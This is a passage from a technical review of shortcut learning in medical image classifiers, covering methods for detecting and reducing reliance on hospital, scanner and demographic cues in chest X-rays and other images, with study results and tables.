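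Their method, called shortcut testing, changes how strongly a network encodes an attribute and checks whether its errors change too. The researchers gave the diagnostic network a second output that estimates age. During training, the signal from this output strengthens the age information in the shared features, or weakens it if its sign is reversed. They trained 125 networks, using 25 settings of this signal and five random starts for each. For every network, they measured the probe's error in estimating age and how much true and false positive rates varied with age. If reliance on age causes this variation, the rates should vary most in the networks that encode age most strongly.

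A negative correlation between probe error and unevenness therefore points to a shortcut. The rank correlation was −0.67 for the biased set and −0.22 for the original NIH data, where the two groups' average ages differed by only three years. For the matched set it was 0.12, which is compatible with zero.

Brown and colleagues also tested a skin model that was less sensitive to acne in older patients. The model encoded age well, and patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than those without it, but the researchers found no significant sign of a shortcut. However, the correlation of −0.18 (P = 0.07) was close to the −0.22 (P = 0.02) that they counted as a shortcut in the X-rays, so they reached different conclusions from similar evidence.

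Shortcut testing examines a way of training networks, so it does not directly test a finished product. It requires many training runs and a record of the attribute for every patient. Weakening the encoding of the attribute can remove useful information about disease, and it lowered overall performance on the original NIH data. Brown and colleagues used the method only for age and race, but a developer could apply it to hospitals or scanners if they were recorded for each patient. It cannot test for a cue that nobody recorded.

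### Comparing hospitals and groups of patients

An external test requires no list of suspected cues. When Sourget and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 networks on PadChest, the AUC for fluid around the lungs was at least 0.85 on unseen PadChest images and 0.72 on NIH images. For pneumothorax, the AUC on NIH images was only 0.56.

When a model scores lower on an external test, different labels or unfamiliar machines could also explain the drop. A model that relies on chest drains or portable machines can still score well on such a test.

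Auditors can expose such cues by comparing subgroups, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did for pneumothoraces with and without drains. The auditor labels the cue, then scores the model separately for each combination of cue and disease. In a 2026 study, Achara and colleagues trained networks on CheXpert images selected so that 90% of the women and 10% of the men had fluid around the lungs. They then tested the networks on equal numbers of women and men with and without the condition. The accuracy gap between the best and worst of these four groups was 41 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 37 for a vision transformer. After training on balanced data, the gaps were 12 and 10 points.

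A gap between groups does not prove that a model uses a shortcut, because some groups are harder to diagnose. On the lymph node images, ResNet-50 had a gap of 40 points when the training data linked the medical centre to the presence of a tumour, and still had a gap of 28 points when the training data were roughly balanced. Much of the 40-point gap may therefore have come from differences in the tissue or the image quality.

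Someone also has to think of the cue and label it before a subgroup comparison can begin. Under complete confounding the comparison is impossible.

### Hiding the relevant anatomy

Auditors can also use masking without a list of cues. They hide the part of the image they think should matter and check whether the model still works.

Sourget and colleagues applied this to 93,203 frontal X-rays from PadChest, using lung outlines drawn by a separate network. They made four altered versions of every image. Two hid the lungs, either along their outline or under a rectangle, and the other two showed only the lungs or only the rectangle around them. The researchers trained DenseNet-121 networks on each version and on the complete images, then tested each network on every version.

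Networks trained and tested on images with a rectangle covering the lungs still had an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. Predictions from the patient's birth year and sex and the X-ray projection had reached only 0.72 and 0.60, so the image outside the rectangle contained further information about the diagnosis.

These scores show what a network can learn from the rest of the image. To see what an ordinary network uses, the researchers tested networks trained on complete X-rays on images with parts hidden. For every condition, these networks did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. Given only the lungs, they scored near or below chance for pneumonia, atelectasis and fluid around the lungs.

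Some legitimate evidence remained when the lungs were hidden. A mask that follows the lungs reveals their shape and leaves the heart visible, and fluid around the lungs can extend past the mask. The rectangular mask hides the lungs' shape and much more of the chest, so scores on those images are better evidence of a shortcut. The poor scores on lungs alone are harder to interpret because networks trained on complete X-rays had never seen lungs cut out of their surroundings.

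The researchers also asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read 75 of the images. In those with the lungs hidden, the resident found two of the 35 cases of disease, one of them an enlarged heart that the mask had left in view. The comparison suggests that the networks used information that doctors do not, but it rests on a single reader, who also found complete X-rays difficult without knowing the projection.

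Sourget and colleagues used the same method on networks trained to detect glaucoma in a collection of 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, taken with three kinds of camera. Doctors look for glaucoma by comparing the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, with the cup, the hollow at the disc's centre. With the disc hidden, the AUC was 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask. With only the disc visible, it was 0.78, higher than the 0.68 for complete photographs, so the networks seemed to be using the right anatomy.

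The researchers then adjusted the mask to show a slightly larger area in the glaucoma photographs only, and the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0. The networks had apparently learned to treat a large disc as a sign of glaucoma, although size alone does not indicate the disease. Disc size varies between populations, so this shortcut could cause more errors in some groups than in others. Hiding the disc could not reveal this shortcut because the cue was part of the disc.

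The mask experiment shows that a good result from masking cannot rule out a shortcut inside the relevant anatomy. It does not prove that a network trained on complete photographs uses disc size, because the edge of the mask makes the size unusually obvious in a disc-only photograph.

### What saliency maps can show

Saliency maps work well for finding cues confined to one part of an image. Sourget and colleagues used SHAP, a method that hides different combinations of image regions and measures how the model's output changes. In an X-ray of a patient with an enlarged heart, the map highlighted a pacemaker as well as the heart. On X-rays with the lungs hidden, the maps highlighted areas near the edge, but the researchers could not see why those areas affected the output.

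Cues spread across an image do not appear as a distinct region on the map, so the maps for COVID-Net could not rule them out. In the eye photographs, SHAP highlighted the optic disc but could not show whether the network was using the disc's size or its proportions.

Some saliency maps reveal more about the image than about the model. Cooke and colleagues cite studies in which the maps stayed almost the same after researchers randomised a network's weights. Such maps may just trace the edges of objects. Cooke and colleagues also point out that experts have to review many maps to find a shortcut this way.

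In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested saliency maps on networks with known shortcuts. In one experiment, networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays. The researchers had added a hospital tag, "MGH", to the training images of children who had not reached puberty. To check whether a network relied on the tag, they pasted it onto images that the network had assigned to other age groups. They counted a network as reliant if more than 85% of these images switched to the youngest group, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

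The maps showed the tag when it was in the image. On a scale where 1 means identical, their similarity to an ideal map that showed only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across four methods. But maps for normal networks, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so someone could easily mistake them for evidence of a shortcut. None of the methods reliably revealed a different planted cue, a blurred background.

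Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. The table gives the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a planted cue.

| Explanation | No warning about cues | Warning about cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 |
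| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Sensitivity to named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, the explanations made participants somewhat less confident in the classifier but did not make them reject it. With a warning, only the group that could test a concept by name rejected it. Radiologists might do better with X-rays than these participants did with dogs, but they would also have to recognise that an unexpected cue was irrelevant.

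*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues and proposes a way to compare these methods. Saliency maps led Zech and colleagues and DeGrave and colleagues to laterality markers, although both teams were already looking for confounding.

### Comparing the maps of three networks

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the inspection of individual maps with a statistic for a whole dataset. Its method, OSCAR, compares the diagnostic network under audit with two others. One predicts a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. The other, a reference network, makes the same diagnosis but was trained on data in which the attribute and the disease were roughly unrelated.

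OSCAR divides every saliency map into blocks and ranks the blocks by importance. The median rank of each block across the test images gives one list of ranks per network. A straight-line fit then predicts the audited network's ranks from those of the reference network, leaving a residual e_audited for each block. The same step for the attribute network gives e_attribute. The final statistic is the correlation

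ρ = corr(e_audited, e_attribute).

A high value means that the regions the audited network weights more heavily than expected from the reference tend to reveal the attribute.

Achara and colleagues selected CheXpert images so that sex predicted fluid around the lungs 99.5% of the time. For a ResNet-50 trained on these images, ρ was between 0.90 and 0.92, and it fell towards zero as the researchers balanced the training data. A linear probe recovered sex with an AUC of 0.924 from the biased network and 0.909 from the balanced one, so it would hardly have distinguished them.

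The way ρ falls may also show whether a cue is localised. In photographs of faces, where gender predicted hair colour, ρ became clearly negative as the data became more balanced. The researchers interpret this as a sign of a localised cue, and the decline towards zero in the X-rays as a sign of a diffuse one. The shadow of breast tissue is a plausible source of the diffuse cue. OSCAR can therefore detect some cues that people would not notice, but it depends on differences between regions, so scanner noise that affected every block equally would not change the ranking.

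Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of the suspect regions inside the networks. On X-rays, accuracy in the worst group rose from 25.9% to 30.3% for ResNet-50 but fell from 34.6% to 33.4% for Inception-v3, so the regions that OSCAR identified were not enough to explain most of the failure. OSCAR's significance test may also produce too many false positives, because it shuffles the blocks as if they were independent. Software enlarges ResNet-50's maps from a 7 × 7 grid, so neighbouring blocks have similar values.

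An average over the dataset can hide a cue that appears in different places in different patients, so in the 2026 study Achara and colleagues compared the three networks' maps image by image. They then sorted the images by recurring pattern into eight "shortcut groups", and an image could belong partly to more than one group. In CheXpert, the patterns linked to sex lay over the breast shadow or the area below the lungs, while those linked to the disease lay over the lungs. The researchers used the groups' error rates to rank held-back images. The top fifth of the ranking contained considerably more than a fifth of the errors, so the groups can help an auditor choose which images to inspect.

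The researchers covered an eighth of each image to check whether these regions mattered. For the transformer on CheXpert, covering the shortcut regions narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups by 7.3 points, while covering random regions widened it by 23.2. For ResNet-50, the choice of region made little difference, since the two kinds of mask narrowed the gap by 5.9 and 5.7 points.

The method worked worst on the lymph node images, where the medical centre was the cue. Covering the shortcut regions widened the gap by 8 to 10 points and lowered accuracy by about 4. A mask cannot remove differences in staining and scanning because they extend over the whole image. Of these tests, this one is the closest to the problem of hospital signatures in X-rays.

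Both methods require labels for the suspected attribute and enough balanced data to train the reference network, and neither can work under complete confounding. The shortcut groups show several places where one attribute may affect a network, but an auditor has to examine attributes such as sex, hospital and scanner one at a time.

### Simulating another scanner

A more direct way to test whether a model depends on a cue is to change only that cue. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping text between COVID-19 images, and Adebayo and colleagues did it by pasting in a hospital tag. A scanner's noise and contrast affect the whole image and can't be pasted in, so testing these cues requires a program that can redraw the whole image.

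Stammel and colleagues trained such a program on PadChest. It converts an X-ray into hidden variables, replaces the recorded scanner with another, and redraws the image from the same variables. This should produce a counterfactual image that shows the same anatomy as if the other scanner had taken it.

The researchers trained 18 networks to detect pneumonia, each on images from either Philips or Imaging Dynamics machines. They trained ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 three times on each manufacturer's images, with a different random start each time. They tested each network on simulated images from the other manufacturer and on real ones matched to the original test set by patient age and pneumonia rate. They measured the change in average precision, which summarises precision at different levels of recall.

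Changes in performance on the simulated images had a correlation of 0.93 with changes on the real ones. For the best simple alteration, a change in sharpness, the correlation was 0.30. Real performance fell when networks trained on Imaging Dynamics images were tested on Philips images, and rose when the scanners were swapped. The simulation correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall for every architecture. When the real test images came from Philips machines, its average error in predicting the change was 0.017, compared with at least 0.041 for the simple alterations. When they came from Imaging Dynamics machines, it did no better than blurring the images.

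The correlation of 0.93 does not mean that the simulation can identify the most robust network. Performance fell for one set of nine networks and rose for the other, and a method that predicts only this difference can have a high correlation. The researchers also report Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order on both tests minus the share in the opposite order. Suppose the simulation separated the two sets perfectly but ordered the networks within each set at random. Of the 153 pairs, the 81 that combine the two sets would be in the right order, and the other 72 would on average split evenly between right and wrong. The expected τ would be 81/153, or 0.53, and the reported value was 0.49. The simulation therefore predicted which change of scanner would reduce performance, but this result gives no sign that it could predict which network would be most robust.

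Agreement was weaker for mammograms. The researchers trained networks to classify breast density in images from one scanner and tested them on three others. The correlation was 0.69. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 96% of cases but underestimated its size, especially for one scanner.

Each pneumonia network was trained on images from only one manufacturer, so the manufacturer could not have helped it predict the diagnosis. The experiment therefore measured how well networks handle an unfamiliar scanner, not whether they had learned a scanner shortcut. An auditor could test for the shortcut by changing the apparent scanner in each image and checking whether a network trained on images from both manufacturers changed its estimate of pneumonia risk.

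That test would be fair only if the program changed nothing but the scanner's look. In the test data, 6.1% of the Philips images showed pneumonia, compared with 2.0% of the Imaging Dynamics images. The program learned each scanner's look without information about the diagnosis, so it might make the lungs look sicker when it gives an image the Philips look. Programs that edit X-rays according to written instructions carry a similar risk. Cooke and colleagues, whose program RoentMod alters chest X-rays, note that such programs can introduce false details.

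Stammel and colleagues' program had also trained on images from every scanner it simulated. A hospital could use this method before it had enough labelled pneumonia cases from a new machine, but it would still need ordinary images from that machine.

### Which cues each method can find

| Method | What it tests | Cues it can find | Cues it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source classifier | Presence | Localised or diffuse traces of a recorded source | Cues unrelated to the recorded source |
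| Probes and ShortKit-ML | Encoding | Attributes with labels | Attributes without labels; for linear probes, indirectly encoded ones |
| Shortcut testing | Dependence | Localised or diffuse cues to a labelled attribute | Unlabelled attributes and weak effects |
| External test | Dependence, indirectly | Markers and processing specific to one hospital | Drains, portable machines and other cues common to many hospitals |
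| Subgroup comparison | Dependence, indirectly | Labelled cues, such as drains | Unlabelled cues and complete confounding |
| Masking the anatomy | Dependence | Cues that extend outside the anatomy, even if nobody suspected them | Cues within the anatomy, such as the size of the optic disc |
| Saliency map | Dependence, indirectly | Visible objects, such as markers and pacemakers | Noise, contrast and blur |
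| OSCAR and shortcut groups | Dependence, indirectly | Cues to a labelled attribute that are stronger in some regions | Evenly spread cues and complete confounding |
| Pasting or swapping a cue | Dependence | Known, localised cues, such as text | Unknown or diffuse cues |
| Counterfactual scanner images | Dependence, if the network trained on several scanners | Diffuse signatures of scanners that the image generator has learned | Scanners absent from the generator's training data |

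## Changes to data and training that reduce reliance on the cues

When disease rates are equal across the training hospitals, recognising the hospital does little to help a network predict disease. This may be why the network trained on Zech and colleagues' balanced group kept its accuracy in Indiana.

*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (Janizek, Erion and DeGrave, 2020) reports the same effect with patients' sex. A DenseNet-121 could tell men's X-rays from women's in Stanford's CheXpert collection with an AUC of 0.9997, but pneumonia was almost equally common in both sexes, at 2.39% and 2.42%. The researchers trained another DenseNet-121 to detect pneumonia. A small second network could not predict patients' sex from its pneumonia estimates better than chance, but it could predict the projection, because 3.9% of the PA images showed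 pneumonia and 2.1% of the AP images did.

### Adding a second hospital

Developers often add data from another hospital in the hope that a more varied training set will help the model generalize. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested this with the NIH collection, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on one collection, then on that collection plus a second, for nine labels and every pairing, which gave 108 comparisons.

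The researchers tested each network on patients from both hospitals, divided into sick and healthy groups at each, and scored it by its accuracy in the group where it did worst. The added training data came from the same hospital as half of the test data, which favoured the larger training set. Worst-group accuracy still fell in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. When the researchers kept the total number of training images constant, it fell in 51%.

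A shortcut is only one possible cause. Median worst-group accuracy was 0.16 for pneumonia, which probably means that the networks missed most of the sick patients at one hospital. Adding a hospital with little pneumonia lowers a network's estimates in general, so more sick patients fall below the threshold even if the network ignores the hospital. Compton and colleagues therefore compared patients whom a rule based only on the hospital would classify correctly with the rest. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose in the first group and fell in the second. A hospital shortcut would produce this pattern more readily than a general drop in the estimates would.

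They then equalised the disease rates by discarding healthy images from the hospital with less disease. Training on the balanced pair gave better results than training on the unbalanced pair in 45 of the 47 cases, but it also beat training on the single hospital in only 33 of those. Where adding the second hospital had already helped, balancing made the result worse in 26 of 61 cases.

Balancing disease rates across hospitals can mean discarding a lot of data. To raise the NIH's pneumonia rate from 1.2% to Mount Sinai's 34.2%, a developer would have to discard about 98% of the NIH's images without pneumonia. Even when the rates are equal, recognising the hospital can still help a model predict the labels if that hospital's labels mean something different, as Mount Sinai's did. Balancing helped most when the hospitals' disease rates differed most.

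### Why reweighting cannot repair complete confounding

Reweighting equalises the rates without discarding images. Janizek and colleagues describe a version that multiplies each image's loss by a weight. For an image with label y from hospital h, the weight is

w = P(y) / P(y | h),

the overall share of images with that label divided by its share at that hospital. In the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai data, where the overall pneumonia rate is 10.3%, the weights would be as follows.

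| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.30 | 1.36 |
| NIH | 8.6 | 0.91 |

With these weights, both hospitals have an effective pneumonia rate of 10.3%. The rare NIH patients with pneumonia count for much more, because they contradict the rule that NIH images are negative.

Reweighting or discarding images does not help when confounding is complete, because no image breaks the link between source and label. In the two-class version of COVIDx, for example, every RSNA image is negative and every other image is positive. Training minimises a weighted sum of losses, Σ w_i L_i, and a network that recognises the source perfectly can bring every L_i close to zero, so the sum is close to zero whatever the weights. Discarding images could equalise the sources' positive rates of 0% and 100% only by removing a whole source, and with it a whole class.

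Reweighting can also struggle when there are only a few counterexamples. In Zech and colleagues' most unbalanced groups, one hospital had a pneumonia rate of 0.1%, or about 10 patients out of 10,000. Raising its effective rate to 5% would give each pneumonia case a weight of 50, and a network with millions of parameters can memorise ten X-rays.

Boland and colleagues tested two methods that focus training on difficult images. GroupDRO concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss, and Just Train Twice gives extra weight to images that a first network got wrong. They trained models to detect pneumothorax in CheXpert images, with artificial noise as the cue. They then measured the gap in sensitivity between sick patients whose images had the cue that went with disease in training and those whose images did not. With a 95% link between noise and disease, neither method reduced the gap,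 which was 0.94 after ordinary training, 0.99 with GroupDRO and 0.98 with Just Train Twice. Both methods reduced the gap when the cue was a small square in a random position. The researchers did not tune either method to their data.

### Cropping and segmenting the lungs

A developer who cannot obtain the missing images can try to remove the cue from the existing ones. A rectangular crop around the lungs removes most corner text and laterality markers. Segmentation removes more of the image by using a separate network to outline the lungs and blacking out everything else, including the shoulders and the space between the lungs.

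Neither method removes a chest drain that crosses the lung, and segmentation keeps the lungs' shape. Cues spread throughout the image also remain. Compton and colleagues trained networks to identify the source of an X-ray from a square at its centre. An 8 × 8 pixel square there contains no marker and very little anatomy, but the networks still distinguished MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images with 99.6% accuracy. They identified which of the four collections an image came from 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

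Segmentation can still help. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, trained networks to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal X-rays in a dataset that mixed several sources. On images from other hospitals and cities, an ordinary DenseNet-121 had an average F1 score of 0.546, and one that received only the segmented lungs scored 0.645. For tuberculosis, segmentation raised the external AUC from 0.576 to 0.667 but left the F1 score almost unchanged.

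A classifier trained on segmented lungs needs segmented images in use as well, so the hospital has to run the segmentation network on every new patient. When Bassi and colleagues gave such a classifier complete COVID-19 test images, its F1 score fell from 0.645 to 0.217. Segmentation can also remove evidence that doctors need, such as the size of the heart.

### Penalising evidence from outside the lungs

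Bassi and colleagues' own method, ISNet, leaves the X-ray whole and trains the network not to use the area outside the lungs. It needs a lung outline for every training image, which a segmentation network can draw. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The network classifies a batch of X-rays, and the program computes the usual classification loss, L_C.
2. For every possible diagnosis, the program traces the network's score back through the layers to the pixels, using a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. If unit k has relevance R_k, its input j receives R_j = Σ_k (w_jk a_j / z_k) R_k. Here a_j is the input's value, w_jk is the weight that connects it to unit k, and z_k is the sum of all the contributions to unit k. An input that supplied a third of z_k therefore receives a third of R_k. The result is a saliency map for each diagnosis.
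3. The program ignores the signs in each map, divides the map by its average inside the lungs, and sets the lungs to zero. What remains is the influence of the background relative to that of the lungs.
4. It condenses the remainder into a number r, which can give most weight to the strongest points, so that a small marker still counts. With the usual settings the penalty is ln(1 + r), which is zero when the background has no influence.
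5. A further term keeps the relevance inside the lungs within a normal range. The program combines both terms into L_LRP and adjusts the network to lower (1 − P)L_C + P·L_LRP, where P sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty has to cover every diagnosis, because a marker associated with COVID-19 could otherwise still affect the prediction by lowering the scores for pneumonia and normal lungs. Training therefore takes longer with more diagnoses. After training, the network needs neither outlines nor maps and runs as fast as before.

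A network trained against a saliency map might learn to produce clean maps while still using the background. Bassi and colleagues argue that this can happen with GAIN, an earlier method based on a different kind of map. To test for it, they added geometric shapes to the background of the COVID-19 training images and varied the shape by diagnosis. ISNet's F1 score was 0.775 whether the test images had matching shapes, no shapes or misleading ones. Under the same three conditions, in that order, the ordinary DenseNet-121 scored 0.775, 0.434 and 0.195, and a vision transformer scored 0.685, 0.496 and 0.327.

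The next table gives average F1 scores without artificial shapes. RRR (Right for the Right Reasons) penalises the output's sensitivity to background pixels. AG-Sononet is a convolutional network with its own attention mechanism. The multi-task U-Net both outlines the lungs and makes a diagnosis.

| Network | COVID-19, external | Tuberculosis, internal | Tuberculosis, external |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISNet | 0.773 | 0.974 | 0.738 |
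| Segmentation, then DenseNet-121 | 0.645 | 0.955 | 0.576 |
| RRR | 0.550 | 0.839 | 0.663 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.546 | above 0.985 | 0.566 |
| GAIN | 0.466 | 0.982 | 0.599 |
| Vision transformer | 0.460 | 0.926 | 0.526 |
| Multi-task U-Net | 0.374 | above 0.985 | 0.524 |
| AG-Sononet | 0.356 | above 0.985 | 0.613 |

ISNet had the highest external scores for both diseases. A developer who looked only at the internal tuberculosis test would have preferred the ordinary DenseNet-121, which did little better than guessing on the external one.

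Image source and diagnosis were completely confounded in the tuberculosis training set, because all the positive images came from TB Portals, a collection of tuberculosis cases, and all the healthy ones came from CheXpert. ISNet could improve on ordinary training because the lung outlines showed where the evidence should be, which was missing from the images and labels. But the penalty does not apply to noise or contrast inside the lungs, which could still reveal the source. This may partly explain why ISNet's own score fell from 0.974 to 0.738, along with differences in patients and disease severity.

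ISNet is more accurately described as a change to training, although Bassi and colleagues call it an architecture. The trained network has exactly the same layers as an ordinary DenseNet-121. Only the loss and the lung outlines differ, and they raised the external COVID-19 score from 0.546 to 0.773. ISNet also resisted artificial shapes when the researchers built it on VGG-19. The networks in the comparison with different designs, such as the vision transformer and AG-Sononet, scored below the ordinary DenseNet-121 on COVID-19.

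In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) also trained networks to keep their saliency maps within the lungs. However, they tested on only one public dataset and made altered copies of images before splitting the dataset, so their gains may not carry over to another hospital.

### Adversarial training

Lung outlines are of little use against a cue such as the projection, which changes the look of the whole chest. Janizek and colleagues tried to make a pneumonia model's estimates independent of it. They first trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert in the ordinary way. They then trained a small second network, the adversary, to guess from the pneumonia estimate s alone whether the image was AP or PA. From then on they alternated between the two, giving the adversary a full pass through the data and then adjusting the pneumonia model on one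 batch to lower

−ln p(y | x) + ln p(v | s).

The first term is the usual loss for the label y given the image x. The second is the log of the probability that the adversary assigns to the true projection v, so the pneumonia model's loss falls when that probability falls. Training continued until the adversary predicted the projection no better than chance.

The researchers compared this with three other ways to deal with the projection. The first reweighted the images, and the second discarded 77,117 AP images to equalise the pneumonia rates. The third gave the model the projection as an extra input during training and set it to the average for every patient in the external test. The table shows the AUCs for pneumonia.

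| Training | CheXpert (internal) | MIMIC-CXR (external) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversarial | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| Reweighted | 0.685 | 0.648 |
| Images discarded | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Projection as an input | 0.793 | 0.715 |

Adversarial training lowered performance by 0.044 on the internal test and raised it by 0.036 on the external test. The same program labelled both collections, so different labelling rules probably don't explain the change. The internal figures are less certain because that test had only 100 pneumonia images.

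Part of the drop in internal performance comes from removing information that was accurate at Stanford. In CheXpert, pneumonia was more common in PA images, the reverse of the usual pattern, so a model that had learned this was likely to make errors elsewhere. At a hospital with the same pattern as the training data, the ordinary model would probably do better. In most hospitals an AP image is real evidence of serious illness, and ignoring it makes a model somewhat less accurate. As with age, though, the doctor may already have this information.

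The adversary would also penalise a perfect detector. Such a detector would call 3.9% of the PA images and 2.1% of the AP images positive, so its output would reveal a little about the projection.

A developer with a record of where each image came from could try to remove information about the hospital by training the adversary to predict the hospital. Janizek and colleagues did not try this. The method would fail under complete confounding, when the source determines the diagnosis, because estimates independent of the source would also be independent of the diagnosis, and the AUC on such data would be 0.5.

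### A teacher trained on unbiased images

Boland and colleagues' method does not require a label for the cue on every image, but it does require some images without the cue. They trained one network, the teacher, on a clean 20% of the data. A second network, the student, learned from the other 80%, in which an artificial cue went with the disease. They attached small classifiers to the inner layers of both networks and trained the student to match the teacher's predictions at each depth as well as the labels. This is a form of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. The student's loss is

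L = L_C + Σ_i D(p_i, q_i),

where p_i and q_i are the student's and the teacher's predictions at layer i, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree.

In the hardest test, every pneumothorax image used to train the student had the cue and no healthy image did. The table gives AUCs for a ResNet-18 on images where the cue was equally common in sick and healthy patients.

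| Cue | Ordinary training | With a teacher | Trained without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | 0.489 | 0.689 | 0.709 |
| Square in a fixed place | 0.533 | 0.747 | 0.755 |
| Square in a random place | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.752 |

Training with the teacher restored nearly all of the lost performance, even though the student's own data were completely confounded. The teacher's images supplied the missing counterexamples, so this result is consistent with the argument about reweighting. On MIMIC-CXR images without an added cue, students with a teacher had AUCs of 0.733 to 0.763, compared with 0.461 to 0.688 after ordinary training.

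Matching the teacher's inner layers was essential to reducing the student's reliance on the noise cue. When the student matched only the teacher's final output, the AUC for the noise cue was 0.606, and sensitivity differed by 0.83 between sick patients with and without the noise. Matching the inner layers as well reduced the difference to 0.38, still well above the 0.13 of a network trained without the cue.

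The main comparisons leave out the teacher on its own, so it is unclear how much the student gained from the larger, biased set. A teacher for real use would also be harder to train, because the clean images in this experiment had no added noise, whereas every real X-ray carries the signature of the machine that took it. A developer would need images of sick and healthy patients from the same machines, in proportions that remove the link between machine and disease. Small mistakes in choosing these images could matter, since the student's results got noticeably worse when 5% of the teacher's pneumothorax images contained the noise or the fixed square. A teacher trained on another hospital's images also worked but needed substantially more of them.

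### Retraining on edited X-rays

Developers can also create counterexamples. RoentMod, an editing program by Cooke and colleagues, adds a disease to an existing X-ray. It converts the image into a compressed numerical form, adds noise, and removes the noise in steps guided by a short text such as "right upper lobe mass". The noise hides the original only partly, so most of the patient's anatomy remains. Cooke and colleagues built the program from two existing image generators without further training. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For the six diseases the researchers went on to use, the requested disease was visible in 89% to 99% of images.

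RoentMod exposes models' use of signs of one disease to detect another, not their reliance on hospital or scanner cues. When the researchers used it to add one disease to normal X-rays, all four existing models they tested changed their estimates for other diseases. In Ark+, a large pretrained model, adding a lung mass raised those estimates by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of the models' responses may have been correct, because RoentMod also enlarged the heart in 92% of the images meant to show oedema and in 35% to 50% of those meant to show other diseases.

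Cooke and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on 65,315 real NIH images and 136,000 synthetic ones. They compared it with a public DenseNet-121 trained only on NIH images.

| Disease and test set | Real images only | Real and synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, NIH | 0.678 | 0.746 |
| Pneumonia, CheXpert | 0.525 | 0.549 |
| Pneumonia, PadChest | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Enlarged heart, CheXpert | 0.734 | 0.798 |
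| Lung mass, PadChest | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The AUCs mostly improved, but for pneumonia the gains at other hospitals were much smaller than at the NIH. Because the researchers did not retrain their own network without the synthetic images, other differences in training may account for some of the improvement. The new network reacted much less to unrelated diseases, though it still overestimated pneumonia when an image showed a lung mass.

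The synthetic images also introduced new correlations into the training data. Sixteen of every seventeen synthetic images had an added disease, so a network could improve its training predictions by recognising that an image was synthetic. Each edit added only one disease, and the retrained network tended to underestimate a disease when another was present. Hospital patients often have several diseases at once, and Cooke and colleagues suggest adding more than one to the same image.
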